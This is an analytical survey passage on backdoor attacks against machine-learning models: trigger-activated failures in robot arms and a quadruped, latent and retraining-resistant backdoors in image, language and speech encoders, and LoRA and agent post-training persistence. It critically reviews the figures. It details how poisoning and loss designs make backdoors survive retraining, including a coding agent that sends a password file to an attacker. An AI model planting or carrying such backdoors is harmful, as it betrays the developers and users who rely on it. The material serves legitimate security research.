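An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA does badly because a vision model learns to treat an upright and an overturned cup as nearly the same, which makes their features hard to separate. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why BadVLA came close to FlowHijack with object states in the Long and Object suites. FlowHijack had a clear advantage only in the other two suites.

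The backdoor depended on the cup being overturned, not just present. In the Goal suite, it activated almost every time the cup was overturned, even at half or twice the size, while the failure rate was about 10% with the cup upright or on its side. Accidental activation is still likely because kitchens contain overturned cups that no attacker put there.

An and colleagues rejected phrases as triggers because wording seemed to have little effect on π0's actions. It still opened a drawer correctly when they added "with cup" to the instruction, and still moved a bowl correctly when they deleted the word "bowl". But they tested a model without a backdoor, which had not been trained to respond to an extra phrase. In Li and colleagues' experiments, phrases triggered backdoors more reliably than objects did.

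In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is the arm's starting pose, so nothing unusual has to appear in the scene. A search algorithm looks for a small change to the joint angles that still activates the backdoor. The attacker supplies poisoned demonstrations and later sets the pose. A maintenance technician could set it during calibration. In simulation, failure rates with the trigger were mostly between 80% and 90%, but in the Long suite two of the five models failed less often with the trigger (46% and 43%) than without it (52% and 54%).

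The contact between a robot's feet and the ground can also be a trigger. *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) studies a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in which a vision-language model chooses where to go and conventional software moves the legs. When the robot walks over a patch of small stones or low spikes, its foot sensors record unusual pressures, and the backdoored model starts choosing destinations near a blue cylinder that stands for a person.

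Starting, stopping and brushing against a wall also produce unusual pressures. The researchers therefore trained the model on 800 examples of these false alarms with harmless destinations, along with 900 examples of normal walking and 124 of the real trigger. They repeated each trigger example six times. In a test on 240 recorded situations, the model chose the attacker's destination in 61 of the 80 situations with the real trigger, 6 of the 80 with a false alarm and 1 of the 80 with normal walking. All 124 trigger examples in the dataset were used for training, and the paper doesn't explain where the 80 in the test came from.

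The paper argues that a robot crossing the patch makes several decisions, so the chance of activating the backdoor at least once should exceed 76%. By the same reasoning, false alarms also become more likely over several decisions. If each decision made without the trigger has an independent 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation in ten decisions is 54%. The researchers also ran the complete robot in simulation, where it turned towards the cylinder, but they did not measure how often.

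### Results on real robots

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that these models are tested mostly in simulation rather than in physical experiments. The table below lists the main success rates from real robot arms. Ranges cover different tasks and models.

| Attack | Tested by | Arm | Attacker's aim | Aim achieved with trigger | Own task completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
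| BadVLA | Guo and colleagues | SO-101 | Task failure | 54–76% | 75–95% |
| Starting pose | Guo and colleagues | SO-101 | Task failure | 90–98% | 79–97% |
| Workshop object | Industrial-arm study | FANUC, xArm 6 | Dropping the item | 36 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| BackdoorVLA | Li and colleagues | Franka | Chosen sequence | 50% | 60% |
| Adjusted trigger, 1% poisoning | Huang and colleagues | PiPER | Chosen sequence | 46 of 80 | 48 of 80 |

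BadVLA's near-perfect results in simulation did not carry over to the real arm. Across the five tasks and five models that Guo and colleagues tested, the models failed an average of about 67% of the time with the trigger and about 14% without it. They attribute this to changes in light and viewpoint, which don't affect a starting pose. However, they were testing a competing method against their own. They also report 100 trials per task but give figures such as 98.3%, which 100 pass-or-fail trials can't produce, so the number of trials behind each figure is unclear.

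*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has fewer trials but reports them more clearly. The researchers used two commercial arms and a model that isn't a VLA model, because it works from images without instructions. In one task the arm sorted screws by colour, and in the other it placed items on a tray. The triggers were common workshop objects lying away from the work area. The researchers altered five demonstrations, 10% of the total, so that the arm dropped an item while lifting it. Industrial controllers reject movements that exceed speed or force limits, but opening the gripper at the wrong moment doesn't exceed them.

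The study ran each combination of arm and task ten times with the trigger and ten times without. On the FANUC arm, the attack worked 9 times out of 10 in each task. On the xArm, it worked 10 times out of 10 in sorting and 8 in boxing. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%, but the combined result of 36 out of 40 is strong. The study doesn't report how a model without the backdoor behaves when the trigger is present. Ordinary errors can't explain much of the result, though, because the backdoored model failed in only 3 of the 40 runs without the trigger.

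Attackers' chosen sequences worked about half the time on real arms. That is almost as reliable as normal operation, since Li and colleagues' Franka arm completed its own task only 60% of the time. It is also no lower than the 48% that the same kind of model, π0-fast, averaged in simulation. Another backdoor they tested, which opens the gripper when the trigger appears, succeeded 94% of the time in simulation but only 20% on the arm. Success in simulation is therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work on hardware.

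Huang and colleagues trained their robot arm with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. A blue cup was both the trigger and the object that the arm was supposed to put on a plate. With the cup present, the arm failed at its own task in 72 of 80 runs and completed the attacker's task in 46. Without the cup, it failed in 32 of 80 runs, so the trigger raised the failure rate from 40% to 90%. The arm completed the attacker's task in 40% to 70% of runs across the four tasks.

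An and colleagues tried FlowHijack on a Franka arm with triggers such as a white bag in the background and a lid on a cup. They describe two cases in which the gripper stopped short of its object and say that the arm failed consistently, but they give no success rates. StepTrigger hasn't been tried on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues say that their arm experiments did not test unfamiliar surroundings or arrangements of objects, where both the robot's normal skill and its response to the trigger could weaken.

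## How can a backdoor survive retraining for a new task?

In transfer learning, a developer downloads a teacher model and retrains it on a smaller set of their own examples to make a student model. A backdoor in the teacher helps an attacker only if it still works in the student.

### What the student keeps

A neural network is a stack of layers. In an image network, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones combine these into more complex features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each label. To build a student, the developer copies every layer of the teacher except the last and adds a new last layer for the new task's labels. The developer then often freezes the first $K$ layers, so that training doesn't change their weights, and trains the rest. Freezing reduces computation and lets the student learn from less data. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao,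 Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer.

An ordinary backdoor depends on the network's last layer. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an input and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for label $k$. The network predicts the label with the largest score $w_k \cdot h(x)$, and poisoning trains it so that a triggered input gets the largest score for the target label $t$. The developer of the student model throws away all the $w_k$, including $w_t$. Some features may still respond to the trigger, but nothing connects them to the attacker's label, and the new task may not even have that label.

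### US signs and Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary backdoor survives this kind of retraining. They froze the convolutional layers (which extract features) of their backdoored detector for US traffic signs and trained three new layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. They did the same with a detector that had no backdoor.

| Teacher | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Drop |
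|---|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| With a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

The trigger lowers accuracy by 2.5 points even without a backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for a drop of about 10.8 points. The effect is real but modest, since the backdoored student still classifies most triggered signs correctly. It also varies by class. On warning signs, the trigger lowered accuracy by 17 points for the student without a backdoor and by 23 for the backdoored one, so most of that drop did not come from the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the drops were 5 and 22 points.

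The neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the US detector also responded to it in the Swedish one. Clean Swedish signs rarely activate these neurons, so training did little to set the strength of their connections to the new layers. When a trigger activates them, they probably change the scores more or less at random. This would explain why the backdoor lowers accuracy without producing the attacker's chosen answer.

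Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before the retraining.

| Factor $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

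The paper reports that $k=20$ lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but the figures show a loss of 6.6 points compared with $k=1$, or 4.4 compared with the honest student. Its summary also gives an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present, which matches the gap between the honest student and the strengthened one at $k=20$, not the original backdoor. Raising $k$ above 50 gains the attacker almost nothing, and clean accuracy is already ten points below the honest student's.

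### Tying the trigger to features

Yao and colleagues designed a "latent backdoor", which gives the attacker a chosen label in the student. The attacker picks a target that the teacher doesn't recognise but a student probably will, such as an employee of a company that is about to install face recognition. The attacker then makes any triggered image produce the same internal features as a photograph of that employee, instead of linking the trigger to a label. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the employee to its system.

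The attacker first gives the teacher a temporary last layer that includes the target, and retrains it on a few photographs of the target and many of other people. The trigger occupies a fixed area of the image. If $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside that area and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ is the pattern, the triggered image is

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\circ x + m\circ\Delta$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses a layer $K_t$ to hold the backdoor and computes the pattern that brings the features of triggered images at that layer closest to the target's. The next step adjusts the teacher's weights $\theta$ to bring them closer still, with the loss

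$$J(\theta) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K_t}(A(x,m,\Delta)),\, \phi\big)$$

Here $F_\theta(x)$ is the teacher's prediction, $F_\theta^{K_t}$ is the output of layer $K_t$, $\phi$ is the average of that output over the target's photographs, and $D$ is the mean squared difference. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second serves the same purpose as the attack loss in an ordinary backdoor, but it contains no target label. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer. The released teacher has no output for the target, so nobody can find the backdoor by checking its labels one by one.

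A small example shows why the student inherits the error. Suppose layer $K_t$ outputs only two features. Photographs of Ann, the target, give values near (1, 5), photographs of Ben give values near (5, 1), and a photograph of Ben with the trigger gives (1.2, 4.8). A student trained to tell the two apart might output "Ann" when the second feature is larger than the first, when the second feature is above 3, or when twice the second minus the first is above 4. All three rules classify clean photographs of both people correctly but classify Ben as Ann when he has the trigger.

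Adding more layers doesn't help, because everything above layer $K_t$ receives only these two numbers. If a triggered photograph of Ben and a real one of Ann give exactly the same numbers, every possible student gives them the same label. If the numbers are only close, a student could in principle separate the two photographs, for example by answering "Ann" only when the second feature is above 4.9. But that rule would also reject real photographs of Ann whose values vary by as much. The argument holds only if the student has Ann as a label and the layers up to $K_t$ stay frozen.

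### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. They trained the digit teacher on 0 to 4 and its student on 5 to 9. They trained the sign teacher on German signs and its student on US ones. The face and iris students started from a network trained on celebrities' faces. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the image.

| Task | Frozen layers | Photographs of the target | ASR | ASR with one photograph | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with an honest teacher |
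|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The student model for signs misclassified about one clean sign in seven, but it gave the attacker's label to every triggered image. This is probably because the attack moves the features of all triggered images towards the average of the target's features, while the features of real photographs are scattered around that average.

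The backdoor didn't compromise clean accuracy on three of the tasks, but the face student's error rate rose from 2.6% to 8.2%, despite the paper's claim that clean accuracy isn't compromised. To save computing, Yao and colleagues retrained the face teacher on only 31 of about 2,600 people, which may have weakened its general ability to recognize faces. An attacker with more computing power might avoid the loss. A developer who had tried another teacher on the same data would notice the lower accuracy, but one with no comparison might accept 91.8%.

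The tables give the clean accuracy of a student whose teacher has no backdoor, but not its response to the trigger. The trigger might sometimes fool that student too, as an adversarial patch would, because the attacker computes the pattern to imitate the target's features before changing the teacher. The pattern does matter, since the attack success rate stayed below 20% when Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns on the traffic-sign task. The attacker can therefore choose the trigger's position and shape but not its pattern, and loses much of the freedom that makes backdoors attractive.

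In three further tests, called "real-world attacks", the attacker's photographs of the target came from a different source than the student's training data. For the sign test, the researchers photographed US stop signs with smartphones, and for the iris test, they cropped eyes out of headshots found online. For the third, they collected pictures of nine political leaders and trained the student on videos of members of Congress. The ASR was 100%, 90.8% and 99.8% respectively, and with a single photograph of the target it was 67.1%, 77.1% and 90.0%. An attacker could also target several politicians at once, in case one of them became president. The ASR stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

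These tests show that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but not that the trigger works through a camera. Yao and colleagues describe a sticker on a road sign as one possible use, but report no test with a printed trigger in the scene. Their trigger is a square with a computed pattern in a fixed corner of the image, and a camera would change both its position and colours.

### How many layers the developer retrains

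The attack fails if the developer retrains enough of the network. Yao and colleagues put the backdoor in the 14th of the face network's 16 layers and varied how many layers of the student model they retrained. The attack success rate fell to 0% when they retrained any layer before the 14th.

In the example with Ann and Ben, the trigger moves Ben's features to (1.2, 4.8) only for one set of early weights. Retraining changes those weights to fit clean photographs. It keeps the features of Ann's photographs close together because the student has to recognise them, but no training example shows what the trigger should do, so the triggered features drift away from hers.

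An attacker could try to place the backdoor in an earlier layer, but in these experiments that failed for layers before the last convolutional layer or the one just after it, apparently because earlier layers have too many outputs to match (about 25,000 in the face network). The developer doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, and retraining every layer on a small dataset lowers the student's accuracy. The attacker also writes the teacher's instructions and can recommend freezing the layers the backdoor depends on. A developer with enough data can ignore that advice as a simple precaution.

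Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, also assumed that the first $K$ layers stay frozen, but expected the developer to try to remove any backdoor. Pruning, a common defence, removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. These neurons would otherwise suit a backdoor because their weights don't change during retraining. The attack therefore uses neurons that are active enough to escape pruning and whose weights still change little when the attacker retrains the network on public data.

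On a face network, this attack succeeded with 95% of triggered images, compared with 48% when the attacker picked neurons at random. On heartbeat recordings, the figures were 93% and 45%. Wang and colleagues don't report how success changes with the number of layers retrained in the student model, so their results don't test the limit that Yao and colleagues found.

### Backdoors made for full retraining

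Developers now often retrain all the layers of a medium-sized image model. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) repeated the latent backdoor with all layers retrained, on aerial photographs in 45 classes. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 2%, which is what random guessing would give.

Their own attack is designed to survive retraining. The attacker collects data similar to the victim's and uses it to train about ten simulated students. The attacker then searches for a trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, that makes all of the students give the target label. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the victim's kind of task and the backdoor together. A last round of training suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger, so the published encoder appears harmless until someone retrains it.

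For a ResNet50 encoder, the ASR on the aerial photographs was 0.01% at release and 87% after the victim retrained every layer on clean data. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, it rose from 6% to 60%, with large differences between runs. The best of four older attacks reached 22% on ResNet50. With ResNets, however, two of the older attacks did about as well as the new one on house numbers and tissue samples. The paper's top figure of about 97% comes from the tissue samples, which have only two classes, so a network that ignored the trigger would score about 50%.

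Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which counts an image from a non-target class only if the student labels it as the target with the trigger but not without it. When the victim and the attacker used different collections of aerial photographs, the flip rate was 87% for ResNet50 and 49% for CLIP.

The flip rate still includes the baseline trigger effect, which could be large here. The attacker designs the pattern to fool simulated students that have no backdoor, so it is a universal adversarial pattern even before the attacker changes the encoder. The main comparisons don't include the same pattern on a student built from an unmodified encoder, so it is hard to tell how much of the 87% comes from the hidden backdoor. Fixed patterns, such as random noise, worked after the poisoning but lost most of their effect during the victim's retraining, which is consistent with the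 designed pattern itself causing many of the flips.

Jin and colleagues give a different explanation. Encoders that had learned the victim's kind of task better before release tended to have a higher ASR after retraining (correlation 0.54), perhaps because the backdoor in such encoders shares features that the student needs. They acknowledge that their mathematical analysis doesn't explain how retraining activates the backdoor.

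The attacker must also guess the victim's task well. An encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers had a flip rate of 45% when the victim retrained it on house numbers, but 0.04% when the victim retrained it on handwritten digits, although the ten labels were the same. Retraining on the attacker's own images with their correct labels also removed the backdoor, but a victim would have those images only by coincidence.

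### Small add-on weights

Retraining every weight of a large language model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the developer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The factor $s$ scales the addition. All the attacker's weights are still in the model, so the addition has to counteract them to remove the backdoor.

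*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compared the two kinds of retraining on three language models with two triggers, the meaningless word "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Every model started with an ASR above 95%. The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and trigger.

| Clean retraining task | ASR after full retraining | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 9–78% | 87–100% |
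| Product reviews (CR) | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 98–100% | 100% |

Retraining with LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in every case. Full retraining usually weakened it on the reviews, though by very different amounts, and did not weaken it on the grammar task. The backdoor may not explain all of the grammar result. The attacker's label there is "not acceptable", and a sentence with "mn" in the middle is ungrammatical, so a model without a backdoor might also choose that label. The comparison doesn't include such a model.

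Many researchers blame the small number of trainable weights. Luong and Chen argue that the additions are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a classifier with a single layer, they prove that the correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered input once

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_{BA}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how strongly the addition favours the correct label, minus the trigger's influence on it. If the two $\rho$ values are equal and $W$ stretches inputs 20 times as much as $BA$, the developer would have to set $s$ above 20. In the trained models, $\sigma_{BA}$ was far smaller than $\sigma_W$ in every layer. Increasing $s$ after training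 made the ASR drop suddenly, as the formula predicts, but very large values also reduced clean accuracy.

Jin and colleagues tested LoRA only once, on the house-number dataset. The ASR was 55%, compared with 54% after full retraining. One run is weak evidence, but an attack designed to survive full retraining would probably do no worse when most of the weights stay frozen.

### Coding agents and robots

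Developers of AI agents often retrain a downloaded language model twice, first on recorded examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor through both stages in three coding models. A trigger comment in a program made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. Before retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in each model.

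| Model size (parameters) | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after clean examples | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The clean examples removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest unchanged. Zhan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens a backdoor. In a separate test, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases that could easily be chance. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each planted comment has an independent 20% chance of working, five comments give a 67% chance that at least one works.

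To strengthen the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues started from the effect of one step of clean training. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{bd}}$ are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and $\eta$ is the step size, then approximately

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

A backdoor should last longer if its loss is very low at the start, or if the two gradients don't oppose each other. The attacker trains for both before releasing the model. This method made a large difference in all three model sizes, even though the attacker had no access to the developer's data. In the largest model, though, planting the original backdoor had already cut the share of software problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the version with the strengthened backdoor solved 5.3%. A developer who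 ran the same benchmark before and after would almost certainly notice the drop.

A backdoor can also survive retraining on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the model responds by revealing its operator's hidden instructions. After the model was retrained to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

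For robots, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked for the parts of a vision-language-action model that users' retraining barely changes. The weights that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements. Zhou and colleagues trained the backdoor only into the stable parts, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. After retraining on clean demonstrations, the ASR on the LIBERO tasks averaged 95%, compared with 32% for BadVLA, and the robot completed 95% of its tasks without the trigger. These rates are adjusted for how often a model without the backdoor fails. On a real Franka arm, the averages were 80% for the new attack and 37% for BadVLA.

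Zhou and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the backdoor survives "arbitrary" retraining. Their method relies on retraining that hardly changes the weights in part of the network, leaving that part almost frozen. A user with enough demonstrations to change the image and language parts substantially would be in the same position as the developer who retrained the early layers of the face network.

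## How can one pre-trained model carry a backdoor into many unknown tasks?

Attacks that survive retraining usually require the attacker to make a good guess about the victim's task or data. In the attack by Yao and colleagues, the attacker picks a person the student model will have to recognise. In the one by Jin and colleagues, the attacker collects data similar to the victim's. Guessing is harder with a popular encoder, because one developer may use it to build a sign reader and another to build a photo search. The encoder's publisher doesn't know these tasks, their labels or data, or how much of the encoder each developer will retrain.

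An attacker can respond by betting on a few likely tasks and steering triggered inputs towards a chosen class in each. The alternative is to give up control of the answer and destroy the features that every task needs. Let $f$ be the encoder and $g$ whatever a developer builds on top of it. If the encoder gives every triggered input the same features $v$, then

$$g\big(f(T(x))\big) = g(v) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

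The system's output no longer depends on the input. This is true for any $g$, so the attacker doesn't need to know the task. Researchers call such a backdoor task-agnostic. But the attacker doesn't know what $g(v)$ will be. For example, a backdoored spam filter is useful to a spammer only if it labels triggered messages "not spam".

### Steering an image encoder towards a chosen class

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) targets classes that the attacker chooses. Image encoders often learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by giving similar features to two crops of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. A developer then runs a smaller set of labelled pictures through the encoder and trains a classifier on the resulting features. The attacker has no access to that later stage. They choose a task and a class that a developer will probably use, such as stop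 signs in a sign reader, and download at least one picture of that class, called the reference image. They also need a collection of unlabelled pictures.

Let $f$ be the original encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $r$ the reference image and $s$ the cosine similarity between two sets of features. For one task and one reference image, the attacker minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,s\big(f'(T(x)),\,f'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\,s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

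The first term gives triggered pictures the features of the reference image. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the reference image's features close to the original ones, so a later classifier still recognises it. The $\lambda_2$ term does the same for ordinary pictures.

In one test, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% with all three terms and 59% without the $\lambda_1$ term. Removing the $\lambda_2$ term cut clean accuracy from 76% to 50%, as expected, but it also cut the ASR to 9%. With the damaged encoder, the classifier mislabeled the reference image, so triggered inputs that imitated that image no longer received the attacker's label.

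The table gives the ASR for three later tasks. The number in brackets is the baseline trigger effect, which is how often a classifier built on the original encoder gave the target label to the same triggered pictures. Jia and colleagues trained the first encoder themselves on CIFAR-10, while Google and OpenAI published the other two.

| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
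|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 98.6% (2.8%) | 99.1% (37.5%) | 99.7% (10.4%) |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.9% (5.5%) | 99.9% (32.3%) | 100% (10.2%) |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | 99.3% (5.4%) | 100% (20.8%) | 99.8% (10.0%) |
| CLIP, without further training | 99.8% (2.0%) | 100% (53.6%) | 100% (10.1%) |

In the last row, CLIP compares a picture's features with those of sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and picks the closest sentence. The unmodified CLIP classified only 12% of house numbers correctly this way, barely better than guessing among ten digits, so the 100% in that column describes an attack on a classifier too inaccurate to be useful. The other results are strong, and in most cases clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

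However, these figures depend on the later classifier recognising the reference image, which an attacker usually can't check. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet. The ASR was 99.7% with one, but only 11.6% and 0.2% with the other two because the classifier mislabelled them. Combining all three brought the ASR to 99.2%, so an attacker can reduce the risk of failure by using several reference images.

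A single encoder can also carry several backdoors. The ASRs were 93%, 100% and 100% when a white, a green and a purple square were the triggers for three tasks. The attacker's unlabelled pictures don't have to resemble the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food, the ASR was still between 85% and 98%.

*BadEncoder* therefore needs much less data than Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which requires labelled pictures from other classes of the victim's task. Both attacks still require the target class to be one of the victim's labels. Jia and colleagues left the encoder unchanged while training each classifier, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive if a developer retrained the encoder. The triggers were digital squares, which covered about a tenth of the picture in the CIFAR-10 tests.

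### One fixed output for every triggered text

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on language models that works without targeting a particular task. The main target was BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that developers adapt to jobs such as sorting reviews or filtering spam. BERT adds a special marker to the start of every text, and most classifiers built on it rely on its output at that marker, a list of 768 numbers. The attack trains the model to produce one predefined output representation (POR) there, such as a list of ones, whenever the text contains the trigger.

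During this training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the correct outputs for everything else. If $h_i$ is the backdoored model's output at position $i$, $h_i^0$ the original model's, and position 0 is the marker, the loss for a triggered text is

$$L = \sum_{i \neq 0} \|h_i - h_i^0\|^2 + \|h_0 - v\|^2$$

up to a constant factor. For clean text, every position, including the marker, has to match the original.

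After a developer has trained a classifier on this output, the attacker can send it triggered texts and see which labels it returns. Shen and colleagues planted several triggers with different outputs to make a useful label more likely. If a classifier scores labels as $Wv + b$, replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses the sign of $Wv$. With two labels and a small $b$, the trigger for $-v$ will usually produce the other label. For tasks with more labels, they divided the output's 768 numbers into three blocks and set each block to all ones or all minus ones, which gives eight possible outputs.

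On average, these eight triggers reached 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-class tasks and 68% in a nine-class task. Sixteen triggers reached 82% of the labels in the nine-class task. An attacker who wants a particular label will therefore often get it, but can't be sure before the developer has finished training.

Shen and colleagues measured success by how many times they had to insert the trigger into a text before the classification changed. With nine rare words as triggers, the average was 2.4 insertions for product reviews and 1.9 for tweets. The word "serendipity" needed only 1.4 and 1.0. Because long texts dilute the trigger, five short nonsense words such as "cf" needed averages of five and six insertions in two collections of emails for spam filtering, which a reader would be more likely to notice.

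The same approach works on tasks that label every word. The researchers trained another version of BERT to change its output at every position. A developer's model then learned to find names of people and places. It labelled 98.5% of the names correctly in clean text and none in text containing "cf".

Unlike the image classifiers in *BadEncoder*, these models had all their weights retrained, usually on 8,000 examples. The number of examples affected the backdoor more than the number of passes through them. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 product reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Shen and colleagues found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples, which means few developers would remove the backdoor by accident.

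A trigger's relevance to the new task affected its survival more than its frequency did. After retraining on product reviews, "great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" 14.8, whereas "can" needed 2.1. "The" appeared about 40,000 times in the retraining data and still needed only 1.7 insertions. Retraining on reviews changes how the model processes words of praise and complaint, but requires little change in how it processes "the".

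Forcing many different texts to the same output leaves a visible pattern in the model's features. When *Patronus* (2025), a paper on finding such backdoors, plotted BERT's features after this attack, triggered texts formed a dense cluster clearly separate from clean ones.

### Sirens and barking dogs

An attacker can write a trigger directly into text, but a trigger for a speech system may have to reach the microphone as sound, and an attacker in the room can't control when someone starts talking. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) presents FAB, an attack designed for this situation. Its triggers are ordinary sounds: a siren, a flute, an oboe or a barking dog. During training, the attacker mixes the sound into speech at a random moment so that the backdoor doesn't depend on timing.

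The attacker starts with a published speech encoder and doesn't have its original training data. To spoil its features, FAB trains a middle layer to give the same output $v$, a list of ones, for all speech that contains the trigger. With $h(x)$ for that layer's output and $\kappa$ for the weight of the attack, the loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\Big(1 - s\big(h(T(x)),\,v\big)\Big) + L_{\text{speech}}(x)$$

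The second part keeps the encoder useful on clean speech by repeating the exercise on which it originally trained. That exercise sorts short slices of audio into clusters of similar sounds, hides some slices and asks the model to predict their clusters from the surrounding speech. If $o_i$ is the model's output at slice $i$, $e_c$ the centre of cluster $c$, $z_i$ the correct cluster, and $\tau$ a constant that controls how sharply the model favours the closest cluster, then

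$$L_{\text{speech}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(o_i, e_{z_i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(s(o_i, e_c)/\tau\big)}$$

Publishers of speech encoders often don't release the cluster centres. Yun and colleagues made substitutes by running other recordings through the published encoder and grouping its outputs. An attacker with the original centres and training data did only slightly more damage than one using the substitutes.

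They tested two encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, on nine later tasks. The table shows the results for HuBERT with a siren at a tenth of the speech's power. For measures marked "error", lower is better.

| Later task | Measure | Honest encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing words | Word error | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Transcribing speech sounds | Error | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
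| Spotting keywords | Accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognising a command | Accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Translating English to German | BLEU score | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Recognising emotion | Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Naming the speaker | Accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Checking whether two speakers match | Error | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Tracking who speaks when | Error | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

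The siren does little harm to the honest encoder's results, so nearly all of the damage comes from the backdoor. The transcripts are useless, but the speaker check still does better than guessing, which would give an error of about 50%. Even without the siren, the backdoor slightly lowers the accuracy of naming speakers, from 81.9% with the honest encoder to 76.9%, and to 70.2% for an encoder whose trigger was a bark.

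WavLM gave similar results, with a word error rate of 98.7% on triggered speech. On HuBERT, the other three sounds disrupted transcription about as much as the siren, though they did less harm to the speaker check. The attack also worked when the siren was ten decibels quieter in both training and testing, with a word error rate of 93%.

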